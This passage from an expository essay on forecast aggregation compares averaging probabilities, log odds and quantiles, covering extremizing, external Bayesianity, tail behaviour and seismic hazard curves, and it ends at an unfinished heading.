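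Where no such record exists, one can take a default power from theory. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, analyse a contest in which someone chooses a combining rule and an adversary then chooses what each expert knows, to make the rule do as badly as possible. Roughly, each extra forecaster must add less information than the one before. For large groups, the best power against this adversary is about 1.73, the square root of 3, measured from a known baseline. The result concerns estimates of numbers under squared error, so applying it to log odds is an extrapolation. Neyman has said that the power should ultimately come from data.

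The condition fails in an example by the philosopher Toby Ord. Three players each receive one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the player with the king wins. Players A and B each look at their own card and put the chance that C will win at 50%. A player holding the king would have said 0%, so C must have it and is certain to win. Raising the odds to any power leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged. Even if the analyst starts from the correct baseline of one third and treats the two reports as independent evidence, the result is only 67%.

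### The average that belongs to each scoring rule

A scoring rule for yes-or-no forecasts assigns a penalty based on the forecast probability and the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, also by Neyman and Roughgarden, shows that the Brier score corresponds to averaging probabilities and the logarithmic score to averaging log odds.

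Imagine someone who must report a probability x and could simply copy an expert chosen at random. They want the report that guarantees the largest improvement on this, whatever happens. Under the Brier score, the improvement over the random expert's average penalty is

mean of (1 − pᵢ)² − (1 − x)² if the event happens,
mean of pᵢ² − x² if it does not.

Raising x increases the first improvement and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Their difference is 2(x − p̄), where p̄ is the mean probability, so the best report is x = p̄. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is the log odds of x minus the average of the experts' log odds, so the best report is the logarithmic pool.

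Suppose one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. Averaging their probabilities gives 5.5%, which improves on the expected Brier score of an expert picked at random by 0.002 whether or not the event happens. Averaging their log odds gives 3.2%, which improves on the random expert's expected logarithmic score by 0.025 either way. Averaging log odds doesn't guarantee an improvement under the Brier score, where 3.2% does worse than the random expert by 0.041 if the event happens.

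The theorem holds for a family of scoring rules and for unequal weights. It is a good reason to choose the scoring rule and the averaging method together. Someone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% should probably use the logarithmic score and average log odds, while someone who regards both as "almost never" can use the Brier score and the mean. But the theorem guarantees an improvement only over a randomly chosen expert. On real questions, other ways of combining forecasts often have a lower Brier score than the mean.

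### Evidence from human forecasters

The largest early test came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers from 2011 to forecast international political events in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 questions. Their model treats each person's log odds as a noisy and underconfident version of the right answer, so it averages the log odds and then extremizes the result by multiplying it by a fitted factor. This had the best Brier score of the methods they tried. Even without extremizing, averaging log odds beat the mean probability and the median. But 69 questions is a small sample, and the best factor was known only in hindsight.

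Jaime Sevilla worried about this kind of overfitting. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) scored several rules on 899 resolved questions from Metaculus, a website where people post and update probabilities. The rules in the rows below give more weight to recent forecasts, and lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
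| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Average log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Mean probability, fitted power 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Average log odds, fitted power 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Average log odds, Neyman and Roughgarden's power, baseline 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| The same, baseline 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Averaging log odds scored better than averaging probabilities on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, even though the Brier score is the one naturally paired with averaging probabilities. Extremizing both averages removed most of this advantage, reducing the gap from 0.006 to 0.001 on the Brier score and from 0.022 to 0.005 on the logarithmic score. So the main problem with the average probability on these questions was that it stayed too close to 50%, and extremizing it with a fitted power corrects that almost as well as switching to log odds.

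Neyman and Roughgarden's power did as well as the fitted ones without any fitting, which makes it better evidence for extremizing than a power chosen afterwards. The best row is less convincing because it uses the share of the 899 questions that resolved "yes", which nobody knew in advance, although Sevilla found signs that this share was fairly stable over time. Weighting by recency mattered more than the choice of average. Without it, the mean scored 0.138 and log odds scored 0.130.

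Too high a power can make the combined forecast worse. In an earlier comparison of 847 Metaculus questions by Simon M, whose script Sevilla adapted, a power of 2.5 improved the Brier score of average log odds only from 0.116 to 0.115, and worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. The extra confidence improved scores slightly on most questions but worsened them sharply on the few where the group was wrong.

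The right power also changed over time. By the site's own measure, Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident from 2020 until these comparisons in 2021, so a power fitted to the early years would have been too strong for the later ones. When Simon M continually refitted the power to the latest 100 questions, the result was almost indistinguishable from plain average log odds over the last 200 or so questions. The forecasters may have become more skilled or learned from their record of underconfidence. On a site that shows forecasters each other's forecasts, they can also correct for unshared information themselves, and extremizing would then correct for it a second time.

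### Evidence from language models

Researchers have compared the same rules on language models, which now provide large panels of forecasters at little cost. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur and colleagues (2025) ran a language model ten times on each question, with web searches, and combined the answers. The questions came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps collecting questions about future events. The mean of the ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140, against 0.1182 for a single run. Extremizing with a power of 1.73 gave scores of 0.1076 for the mean and 0.1085 for average log odds. The choice of average again mattered little once both were extremized.

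When the researchers fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, so a little over half of the gain remained. Because the ten forecasts come from the same system, unshared evidence may not be the main reason for the gain. The researchers present the correction as a remedy for the models' own biases. Superforecasters' predictions on the benchmark scored best when extremized with a power of 1.72, which shows that even very good forecasters sometimes need more extremizing than the teams in the earlier research did.

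The mean did better in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), which asked 15 models about prediction-market questions without web search. On the 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended, the mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343. Averaging log odds also did worse than the mean, scoring 0.360 against 0.312 for the ten larger commercial models and 0.378 against 0.340 for the five small ones. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, better than all three rules. The models' forecasts were confident but not very accurate, so any rule that kept more of that confidence would do worse, and extremizing would have raised the error further. A regression trained on earlier questions reached 0.241, partly by giving nine of the 15 models negative weights.

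Peng and colleagues compared the rules on a much larger scale, using ForecastBench predictions from 70 models. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, found the best model in each, and combined every pair of weaker ones, 1,121 pairs in all. The table gives the share of pairs that met each standard, measured by Brier score.

| Rule | At least as good as both members | At least as good as the group's best model | Within 5% of the best model |
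|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 66% | 6% | 31% |
| Average log odds | 61% | 5% | 33% |
| Fitted weights on probabilities | 96% | 28% | 65% |
| Fitted weights on log odds | 91% | 7% | 42% |

With equal weights, the two rules performed almost equally well. Fitting the weights mattered far more than the choice of rule, especially when averaging probabilities. Because the fitted weights did not have to add up to 1, they could also correct a pair of models that gave "yes" too much probability overall. Multiplying the log odds by a constant can't do this when the forecasts are on both sides of 50%. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating single models does not generally account for the gains, so some of the improvement must come from combining different forecasts.

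## Updating the combined forecast when evidence arrives

After a group has combined its forecasts, new evidence usually arrives before anyone knows the outcome. The group can apply Bayes's theorem to the combined forecast, or have each forecaster update and then combine the new forecasts. For a mixture with fixed weights, these two procedures generally give different forecasts.

Suppose two forecasters predict how long it will be before an animal disease first infects a person. Each assumes a constant yearly rate λ, so the probability of no infection in the first t years is e^(−λt). One forecaster's rate is 0.5, an average wait of two years, and the other's is 0.02, an average wait of 50 years. The combined forecast initially gives them equal weight, and five years then pass without an infection.

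### How evidence changes the weights

Let ℓ(x) be the probability of the evidence if the unknown quantity equals x. Forecaster i gave the evidence an overall probability of

pᵢ = ∫ ℓ(x)fᵢ(x) dx,

and Bayes's theorem gives that forecaster an updated density of ℓ(x)fᵢ(x)/pᵢ. Updating the mixture means multiplying it by ℓ(x) and rescaling:

c · ℓ(x) · Σ wᵢfᵢ(x) = c · Σ wᵢpᵢ · (forecaster i's updated density).

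The result is a mixture of the updated forecasts, but with new weights:

new wᵢ = wᵢpᵢ / Σ wⱼpⱼ.

Each forecaster's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened. The fast forecaster gave a probability of 8.2% to five years without an infection, and the slow forecaster gave 90.5%. If they started with equal weights, the slow forecaster's weight rises to 0.905/(0.905 + 0.082), or about 92%. The group's yearly rate falls from 0.26 to 0.06.

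If each forecaster updates first and the group then averages using the old weights, the factors pᵢ are not used. The last column of the table shows the result.

| Years without an infection | Weight on the slow forecaster | Yearly rate, updated mixture | Chance in the next five years, updated mixture | Same chance, updated forecasts averaged equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.26 | 51% | 51% |
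| 1 | 62% | 0.20 | 41% | 51% |
| 2 | 72% | 0.15 | 32% | 51% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.06 | 16% | 51% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.02 | 10% | 51% |

The last column never changes because each forecaster assumes a constant rate, so five quiet years don't change their forecasts of the remaining wait. A fixed rule that uses only the current forecasts then gives the same answer as at the start. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, makes the general point that updated forecasts need not contain all the information in the original ones. A group that wants to reweight its members must therefore keep their old forecasts.

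Going back to equal weights also contradicts the group's first forecast. The mixture initially gives a 41% chance of ten years without an infection. Resetting the weights after five years implies a 24% chance, and resetting them every year implies 10%.

Repeated surveys can have this problem. If a survey asks the same experts every year when something will happen and publishes an equal average of their curves, each edition returns experts whose earlier forecasts did badly to equal weight. In the example, the published curve would move one year later each year. The problem would be smaller if experts revised their own views, but the equal average would still not reflect how well each of them had predicted the wait so far.

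### Why the mixture's rate always falls

After t years without the event, the mixture's rate h(t) is the average of the forecasters' rates at their current weights, Σ wᵢ(t)λᵢ. The weight formula implies that each weight changes at a speed of

−wᵢ(t) · (λᵢ − h(t)),

so forecasters with above-average rates lose weight and the others gain it. Multiplying by λᵢ and adding up gives the speed at which the group's rate changes:

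−Σ wᵢ(t) · (λᵢ − h(t))².

When each forecaster's rate is constant, the slope of the mixture's rate over time is minus the variance of the forecasters' rates at the current weights. The slope is negative unless all the forecasters with positive weight agree on the rate, so a mixture of different constant rates always has a falling rate. In the example, the rate initially falls at 0.058 a year. After ten years it falls at only 0.002 a year, because almost all the weight is already on one forecaster. The rate never goes below 0.02.

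The group's rate falls because every quiet year is evidence for the slow forecaster, although neither forecaster thinks the disease is becoming less dangerous. The same thing happens with a box of light bulbs, half fragile and half durable. The fragile ones tend to burn out first, so the failure rate among the bulbs still working falls even though no bulb improves.

### External Bayesianity

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if combining the forecasts and then updating gives the same result as updating each forecast and then combining them. The requirement applies to evidence that all the forecasters see and interpret with the same likelihood ℓ(x). Albert Madansky proposed this requirement in 1964. RAND's *Externally Bayesian Groups* describes an externally Bayesian group as one whose decisions look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian.

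The logarithmic pool meets it. Pooling the updated densities gives

c · Π (ℓ(x)fᵢ(x)/pᵢ)^wᵢ = c′ · ℓ(x) · Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ,

which is the original pool multiplied by the likelihood and rescaled. The likelihood appears exactly once because the weights add up to 1. The factors pᵢ do not depend on x, so they disappear into the constant c′. These are the same factors that change the weights in a mixture, so the logarithmic pool discards the record of who predicted the evidence well.

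For the two disease forecasters, the pooled density is proportional to e^(−0.5x/2) · e^(−0.02x/2) = e^(−0.26x), which has a constant rate of 0.26. After five years without an infection, the pool's rate is still 0.26, whether we pool or update first. The mixture's rate also starts at 0.26, but even before any evidence arrives, the chance of an infection within five years is 73% under the pool and 51% under the mixture.

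"No infection yet" is especially simple evidence because it rules out some dates and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that logarithmic pooling commutes with ruling out possibilities even when the weights do not add up to 1. For other evidence, the weights must add up to 1. If two forecasters each had a weight of 1, for example, the group would count every shared observation twice.

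Quantile averaging is not externally Bayesian in general. Suppose forecasters A and B, with their means of 100 and 120 cases, both learn of an early estimate of 110 cases with a standard error of 10. If they update before averaging, the combined forecast has a mean of 111.5 and a standard deviation of 5.8. If they average before updating, it has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 6.0. The logarithmic pool has a mean of 114.3 and a standard deviation of 5.3 in either order.

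### Which rules have the property

*LLM-Prior* (2025) calls external Bayesianity its most important reason for preferring the logarithmic pool to the mixture, and states that no other rule has it. The theorems behind that statement have conditions. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool with non-negative weights adding up to 1 is the only externally Bayesian formula. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, then gave a more general result. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, set out its two main conditions:

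- Apart from rescaling, the group's density at x depends only on x and on the members' densities at x.
- The possible outcomes can be divided into at least four sets that matter, meaning that none of them is negligible.

Under these conditions, an externally Bayesian rule must have the form

f(x) = c · g(x) · Π fᵢ(x)^wᵢ,

where the weights add up to 1 and g is a fixed bounded function that no forecast affects. The function g might represent the opinion of the person doing the combining. In this general version some weights can even be negative. Koliander and colleagues show that for densities, requiring the group to accept any distribution that all its members share removes g and leaves the ordinary logarithmic pool.

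The first condition excludes quantile averaging, because that rule combines densities at different values of x. Koliander and colleagues note that if this condition is dropped, other externally Bayesian rules exist, though they have no simple structure.

A group also has to choose between this property and the mixture's consistency across events. Koliander and colleagues show that the only rule with both is to adopt one forecaster's distribution and ignore everyone else's.

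### The case for making the order irrelevant

If the order of pooling and updating matters, members may argue about it. Faria and Smith cite Howard Raiffa's 1968 observation that people could try to increase their influence by insisting that the group pool its opinions before seeing an experiment's result. The fast forecaster would instead have a reason to demand a new average after five quiet years. An externally Bayesian group avoids this dispute, and its members need not meet again after the data arrive.

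*Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) gives a stronger argument, in which a company loses money by averaging. Half its board gives an anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and a balloon factory 1/3. The other half reverses these probabilities, and everyone treats the two outcomes as independent. A broker charges $20,000 for a bet that pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member gives this a probability of 5/9, which makes the bet worth about $20,600, so the board buys it.

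The anvil factory then fails, so the first bet will now pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The broker offers another bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. The board's equal average gives that a probability of 1/2, so the board values the bet at $18,500 and buys it. The board has now spent $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whether the balloon factory succeeds or fails. If the anvil factory had succeeded, a matching second bet would have produced the same loss.

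This is a good argument against keeping the weights fixed, but not against mixtures. The members who doubted the anvil factory gave its failure a probability of 2/3, and the others gave it 1/3. When the factory fails, the doubters' share should therefore rise from 1/2 to 2/3 under the weight formula. The doubters are also more confident in the balloon factory, so the updated mixture gives its failure a probability of 4/9. The second bet is then worth only about $16,400, and the board turns it down.

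Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, nevertheless calls the failure to update properly "a death penalty for the averaging rule". Dietrich assumes, as most of this literature does, that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' current beliefs. A mixture with updated weights breaks that assumption because it also depends on their past forecasts. That may be a defect for a committee whose opinion should reflect only what its members now think, but a forecaster who has the old forecasts has no obvious reason to ignore them.

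The logarithmic pool avoids the sure loss, but it would make the board refuse the first bet, which all its members want. It gives each of the four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so it puts the chance that exactly one factory succeeds at 1/2, although every member says 5/9. Russell and colleagues prove that if a rule based on current beliefs commutes with updating and treats all members alike and all possible outcomes alike, it must sometimes change a probability on which all members agree.

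According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, argued that a combined distribution is not one individual's belief and need not behave like that of a single Bayesian.

### Whether the weights should respond to evidence

When the forecasters represent rival hypotheses, the weights are the probabilities of those hypotheses, and evidence should change them, as in Bayesian model averaging. For example, if the infection rate is either 0.5 or 0.02 per year, five years without an infection favour the lower rate by 11 to 1. Keeping the weights fixed would discard this evidence.

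Yang uses a more extreme case to question external Bayesianity. Alice gives a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. They then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, while Bob still says that it is severe. Averaging their new opinions gives a mild outbreak a probability of 1/2. Updating their original mixture gives it 1/11, because Alice had considered any outbreak unlikely. (The logarithmic pool gives no answer, since each of them now rules out what the other believes.)

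Yang proposes a weaker requirement, under which the order has to be irrelevant only when all the experts gave the evidence the same probability. Such evidence gives no reason to trust one expert more than another. Suppose the disease forecasters had both given a 30% chance that the government would vaccinate livestock. If it does, and they cut their rates to 0.25 and 0.01, their weights stay equal and the two procedures give the same forecast. Yang proves that, with at least four possible outcomes, the mixture is the only method that meets this requirement and two conditions about respecting unanimous opinion.

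Faria and Smith report that it seemed perverse to Lindley that an externally Bayesian group must fix its weights in advance, when later evidence may show which members are the better forecasters. In response, they relax the externally Bayesian property for forecasts of several linked quantities, so that the weights for one quantity can depend on what the group has learned about another.

Reweighting is harder to defend when no forecaster's distribution is a complete hypothesis. Suppose the true infection rate is 0.1 per year, and one forecaster's rate is too high and the other's too low. Ten years without an infection would have a 37% probability, but would lower the mixture's rate to 0.024, about a quarter of the true value. Reweighting can identify the better of the two forecasts, but not a rate between them.

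The logarithmic pool's constant rate of 0.26 is no better in that case, because it would not change even after 20 quiet years, which have a probability of only 0.6% at that rate. The underlying problem is that both forecasters claim to know the rate exactly. Suppose instead that each is unsure of the rate and gives it an exponential distribution, with means of 0.5 and 0.02. After five quiet years, the fast forecaster's rate falls from 0.5 to 0.14, and the logarithmic pool's falls from 0.15 to 0.06. The pool updates only as much as its members do, while a mixture also shifts weight between them.

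Whether to reweight forecasters based on their predictions also depends on the purpose of the combination. Yang acknowledges that someone deciding on behalf of Alice and Bob might think it unfair to give Alice less say because of a bad prediction. Reweighting may also be inappropriate in a report of what a profession believes, where each member's opinion counts regardless of their record.

These results do not cover evidence that only some forecasters have seen. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) points out that external Bayesianity does not apply when the combined distributions rest on separate data. If one of two equally weighted forecasters learns something that multiplies their odds of an event by 9, the odds in their logarithmic pool rise only by a factor of 3, the square root of 9. Multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the forecasts and divides out their shared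 prior, counts the new evidence in full. Five years without an infection is about as public as evidence can be, though Dietrich describes, without necessarily endorsing, a strict Bayesian view on which evidence is almost never public, because even two people who watch the same car arrive see it from slightly different angles.

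## How each rule treats the tails

People often combine forecasts to plan for rare events, such as a flood or an epidemic that fills every hospital bed, and the choice of rule can matter most for them. Suppose a clinic will lose its funding if next month brings fewer than 85 cases. Forecaster A, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, gives this a 6.7% chance. Forecaster B, with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5, gives it almost none. The table shows the chance of fewer than 85 cases and of two high counts.

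| | Fewer than 85 cases | More than 130 | More than 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 6.7% | 0.13% | 1 in 3.5 million |
| Forecaster B | 1 in 800 billion | 2.3% | 1 in 1 billion |
| Mixture | 3.3% | 1.2% | 1 in 7 million |
| Quantile average | 0.04% | 0.38% | 1 in 21 million |
| Logarithmic pool | 1 in 2 million | 1.3% | 1 in 26 million |

The mixture's probability of fewer than 85 cases is about 80 times the quantile average's and 70,000 times the logarithmic pool's. But the logarithmic pool gives the highest probability of more than 130 cases, because its centre is at 116 and the other two have means of 110. For moderately rare events, the location of the combined forecast can matter more than the thickness of its tails, but further out, thickness determines how the three probabilities rank.

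### Normal, exponential and power-law tails

When the forecasts are normal, the mixture's far tail is almost the same as the widest member's tail multiplied by that member's weight, because the narrower members' densities shrink faster, wherever they are centred. For A and B, the standard deviations that determine how fast the far tails shrink are 10 for the mixture, 7.5 for the quantile average and 6.3 for the logarithmic pool. In a normal distribution, the chance of a value at least 60 cases above the mean is about one in a billion if the standard deviation is 10, and less than one in a million billion if it is 7.5.

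The two forecasters of an animal disease expected average waits of 2 and 50 years before the first human infection, and their distributions have exponential tails. If the average wait is μ years, the chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−t/μ), and the θ-quantile is −μ ln(1 − θ).

- The mixture keeps the slowest decay, so far out it is ½e^(−t/50). This is also why its yearly rate falls as quiet years pass.
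- Averaging the quantiles averages the two values of μ, which gives an exponential distribution with a mean of 26 years.
- The logarithmic pool's constant yearly rate of 0.26 means an average wait of only 3.8 years.

The chance of waiting more than 100 years is 6.8% under the mixture, 2.1% under the quantile average and about five in a trillion under the logarithmic pool.

A power-law tail is much heavier. The chance of exceeding x is (c/x)ᵃ for some scale c, so with an index a of 2, doubling x divides the chance by only four. A smaller index means a heavier tail. If one member has index a and weight w, and every other member has a larger index, the mixture's tail is again w times that member's.

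For the quantile average, look at the value that a forecaster expects to exceed with a small probability p. For the heaviest member this value is c·p^(−1/a), and as p shrinks it becomes far larger than the corresponding values of the other members. The averaged value is then approximately

x = w · c · p^(−1/a), which rearranges to p = wᵃ · (c/x)ᵃ.

The quantile average's tail is wᵃ times the heaviest member's tail, where w is that member's weight and a is its tail index. The logarithmic pool raises each density to its weight and multiplies the results. Each density falls as x^(−(aᵢ + 1)), so the pool's tail index is the weighted average of the members' indices.

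| Members' tails | Mixture | Quantile average | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Widest member's tail, times its weight | Normal, with the average standard deviation | Normal, with the average precision |
| Exponential | Slowest-decaying member's tail, times its weight | Exponential, with the average mean | Exponential, with the average rate |
| Power law, heaviest index a | Heaviest member's tail, times w | Heaviest member's tail, times wᵃ | Power law, with the average index |

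Suppose two equally weighted forecasters give the chance of a loss above x million dollars as 1/x² and 1/x⁴. For a loss above $100 million, the first gives 1 in 10,000 and the second 1 in 100 million. The mixture gives 1 in 20,000, the quantile average about 1 in 35,000 and the logarithmic pool 1 in a million. For larger losses, the quantile average's probability approaches half the mixture's, while the logarithmic pool's keeps falling relative to both.

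### When quantile averaging thins the tail without limit

Fakoor and colleagues prove a general result (Proposition 5) for two forecasters with densities f₁ and f₂. They assume that f₂(x)/f₁(x) shrinks to zero as x grows, so the first forecaster has the heavier tail, and that both weights are strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture's density then becomes proportional to f₁ as x grows. If f₁ is also log-concave, the density of the quantile average shrinks to zero relative to f₁.

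A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upwards. The normal and exponential densities meet this condition, but power laws do not. For equal weights, a short argument shows what the condition does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the forecasters' quantiles at the same level, let x be the midpoint between them, and let f be the density of the quantile average. Since f is the harmonic mean of the densities at the matching quantiles,

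f₁(x)/f(x) = ½ · f₁(x)/f₁(x₁) + ½ · f₁(x)/f₂(x₂).

Log-concavity means that f₁(x)² is at least f₁(x₁) · f₁(x₂). The product of the two ratios on the right is therefore at least f₁(x₂)/f₂(x₂), which grows without limit by assumption. If the product of two positive numbers grows without limit, so does their average. So f₁(x)/f(x) grows without limit, which means the quantile average has a lighter tail than f₁.

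Fakoor and colleagues note that log-concavity is a stronger condition than the result needs. For example, the result also holds for the lognormal distribution, which is not log-concave. When the heavier member's quantiles are much larger than the others', the quantile average's tail probability at x is close to that member's tail probability at x/w, where w is the member's weight. If the heavier member is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1 and a weight of ½, the quantile average keeps about 13% of the member's tail probability at ten times the member's median and 3% at 100 times. The mixture keeps 50% at both.

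The conclusion is false for power laws, because wᵃ does not depend on x. The quantile average's tail probability is a constant fraction, w^(a − 1), of the mixture's. With two equally weighted forecasters, that fraction is ½ for a tail index of 2 and ¼ for an index of 3. If the forecaster with the heaviest tail has a weight of only 10%, the fraction for an index of 3 is 1/100.

If the index a is below 1, the constant exceeds 1 and the quantile average has the heavier tail. With a = ½ and equal weights, the quantile average keeps 71% of the heaviest member's tail and the mixture keeps 50%. The theorem that the quantile average has the smaller variance doesn't apply here, because a power law with an index of 1 or less has no finite mean or variance.

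Cooke's complaint about thin tails therefore applies most strongly to normal and exponential forecasts, and less to power-law forecasts. Fakoor and colleagues conclude that a combination should not automatically have a thin or a thick tail, and they favour weights that can vary by quantile.

### What each error costs

In a mixture, one forecaster can determine the far tail. If only one forecaster considers extreme values possible, the mixture's probability of exceeding an extreme value is that forecaster's probability multiplied by their weight. If their weight is 10%, a town that plans for a one-in-1,000 flood would build for the flood that this forecaster considers one-in-100.

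A fictional example in *More on averaging quantiles*, part of a TU Delft online course, shows how the choice of rule affects a published interval. Two experts estimate the probability that a dike will fail in severe conditions. The first gives a median of 5% and a 95th percentile of 10%, and the second gives 85% and 90%. Based on their performance on test questions, they receive weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The mixture has a median of 6%, close to the first expert's, but a 95th percentile of 86%. Averaging the quantiles gives a median of 13%, which is above the first expert's 95th percentile, and a 95th percentile of 18%, which is far below anything the second expert considers plausible. Someone who trusts the first expert would therefore prefer the mixture's median and the quantile average's upper limit.

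The mixture's tail can also depend on a choice nobody thought much about. Suppose ten forecasters agree on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, but nine use a normal curve and one uses a heavier-tailed curve, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The nine each give a one in a billion chance of a value more than six of the normal curve's standard deviations above the median, while the tenth gives one in 600. The mixture gives one in 6,000, almost entirely because of one person's choice of curve.

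Averaging makes the opposite error when a minority knows something important. Suppose nine engineers expect next winter's highest flood to reach 2 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The tenth engineer has found sediment from forgotten floods and expects 4 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, which implies a 50% chance of a flood above 4 metres. The equal mixture puts that chance at 5%, the quantile average at about one in 100 million and the logarithmic pool at less than one in a billion. A council that used either average would therefore ignore the risk that the tenth engineer had identified.

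Ignoring a correct extreme forecast is usually worse than following a mistaken one, because it may lead to deaths rather than wasted money on protection. That favours the mixture for safety decisions, but it doesn't justify accepting every extreme forecast. The council should first ask the tenth engineer for the sediment evidence and show it to the other nine.

### Averaging earthquake hazard

Earthquake engineers have argued about this choice for decades. They need to know how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level, often for return periods far longer than the instrumental record. An analyst typically builds a logic tree, where each fork offers alternative models of something uncertain, such as how often a fault ruptures or how quickly shaking fades with distance. Each complete path through the tree, called a branch, has its own weight and produces a hazard curve,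 which gives the yearly chance of exceeding each level of shaking.

The "mean hazard" is the weighted average of the branches' exceedance probabilities at each level of shaking, so it is a mixture. The alternative is to report percentiles, which engineers also call fractiles. The median curve has half the total weight above it and half below. Like a quantile average, it limits the influence of outlying branches, but a quantile average would average the branches' shaking levels at each exceedance probability.

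In this example, one branch comes to dominate the mean. Ten equally weighted branches all give a yearly chance of 1 in 100 of shaking above 0.1 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Each time the level of shaking doubles, the chance falls by a factor of 16 in nine branches and by a factor of four in the tenth.

| Shaking above | Nine branches, and the median | Tenth branch | Mean | Tenth branch's share of the mean |
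|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 g | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 0.2 g | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,200 | 31% |
| 0.4 g | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 10,000 | 64% |
| 0.8 g | 1 in 410,000 | 1 in 6,400 | 1 in 56,000 | 88% |

The tenth branch has the same weight in every row, but its share of the mean rises from 10% to 88%. The effect on the building's design is smaller. An engineer designing for shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would use 0.32 g from the median curve and 0.40 g from the mean. Averaging the branches' shaking levels would give 0.38 g.

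### How far the mean is from the median

Real logic trees have many branches, and their results often follow a lognormal distribution. Kwong and Jaiswal (2023), in *Uses of epistemic uncertainties in the USGS National Seismic Hazard Models*, found this a reasonable approximation in most of the cases they examined in California and Hawaii. Let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithm of shaking across branches, at a fixed exceedance probability. Suppose also that each curve falls as the power k of shaking, so k is its steepness. A branch whose shaking is e^(σz) times the median then has an exceedance probability e^(kσz) times the median. Averaging over a standard normal z gives

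mean probability / median probability = e^(k²σ²/2).

The ratio of the mean to the median is smaller when comparing levels of shaking at the same probability: R = e^(kσ²/2). With k = 2.5 and σ = 0.5, the mean is 2.2 times the median in probability and 1.4 times in shaking. The mean lies kσ/2 standard deviations above the median, so its percentile rises as the curves get steeper. For σ = 0.5, it is at the 65th percentile if k is 1.5 and at the 81st if k is 3.5.

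Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, compared 30 studies of individual sites, nearly all nuclear. The ratio R was mostly between 1.0 and 1.5 and clustered around 1.2, but it was two or three times as high in a few studies. They consider R a poor measure of uncertainty because it is very sensitive to outlying branches. They also note that the mean is often close to the median at short return periods and moves towards higher percentiles, such as the 84th, at long ones.

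Adams and Halchuk's *Uncertainty spread in the 5th Generation seismic hazard results used in NBCC2015* reports figures from Canada's national model for specific cities. Each figure is the level of shaking, at a vibration period of 0.2 seconds, that the city has a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years.

| City | Mean | Median | Ratio | Percentile of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tofino | 1.459 g | 1.351 g | 1.08 | 68.5 |
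| Vancouver | 0.842 g | 0.611 g | 1.38 | 71.5 |
| Montreal | 0.587 g | 0.409 g | 1.44 | 71.5 |
| Toronto | 0.248 g | 0.160 g | 1.55 | 81.5 |

Tofino sits directly above a well-studied fault boundary, but Toronto has few earthquakes from which to estimate a rate. Estimates therefore vary more across Toronto's branches, and the most extreme ones raise the mean more than they do for Tofino. Toronto's 98th percentile is 0.987 g, four times its mean.

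The mean and median are closer in the 2023 US model. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2023) reports little separation between them at most of the five sites tested, but doesn't state a ratio. The 5th and 95th percentiles of shaking differed by a factor of two or three. If the branches are lognormal and k is 2.5, that range implies a mean-to-median ratio of roughly 1.06 to 1.15. The true spread may be larger, because the researchers simplified the logic trees and left out some sources of uncertainty. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* shows where the mean falls among the model's branches and warns that averaged hazard "can be dominated by outlier branches".

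### The case for the mean

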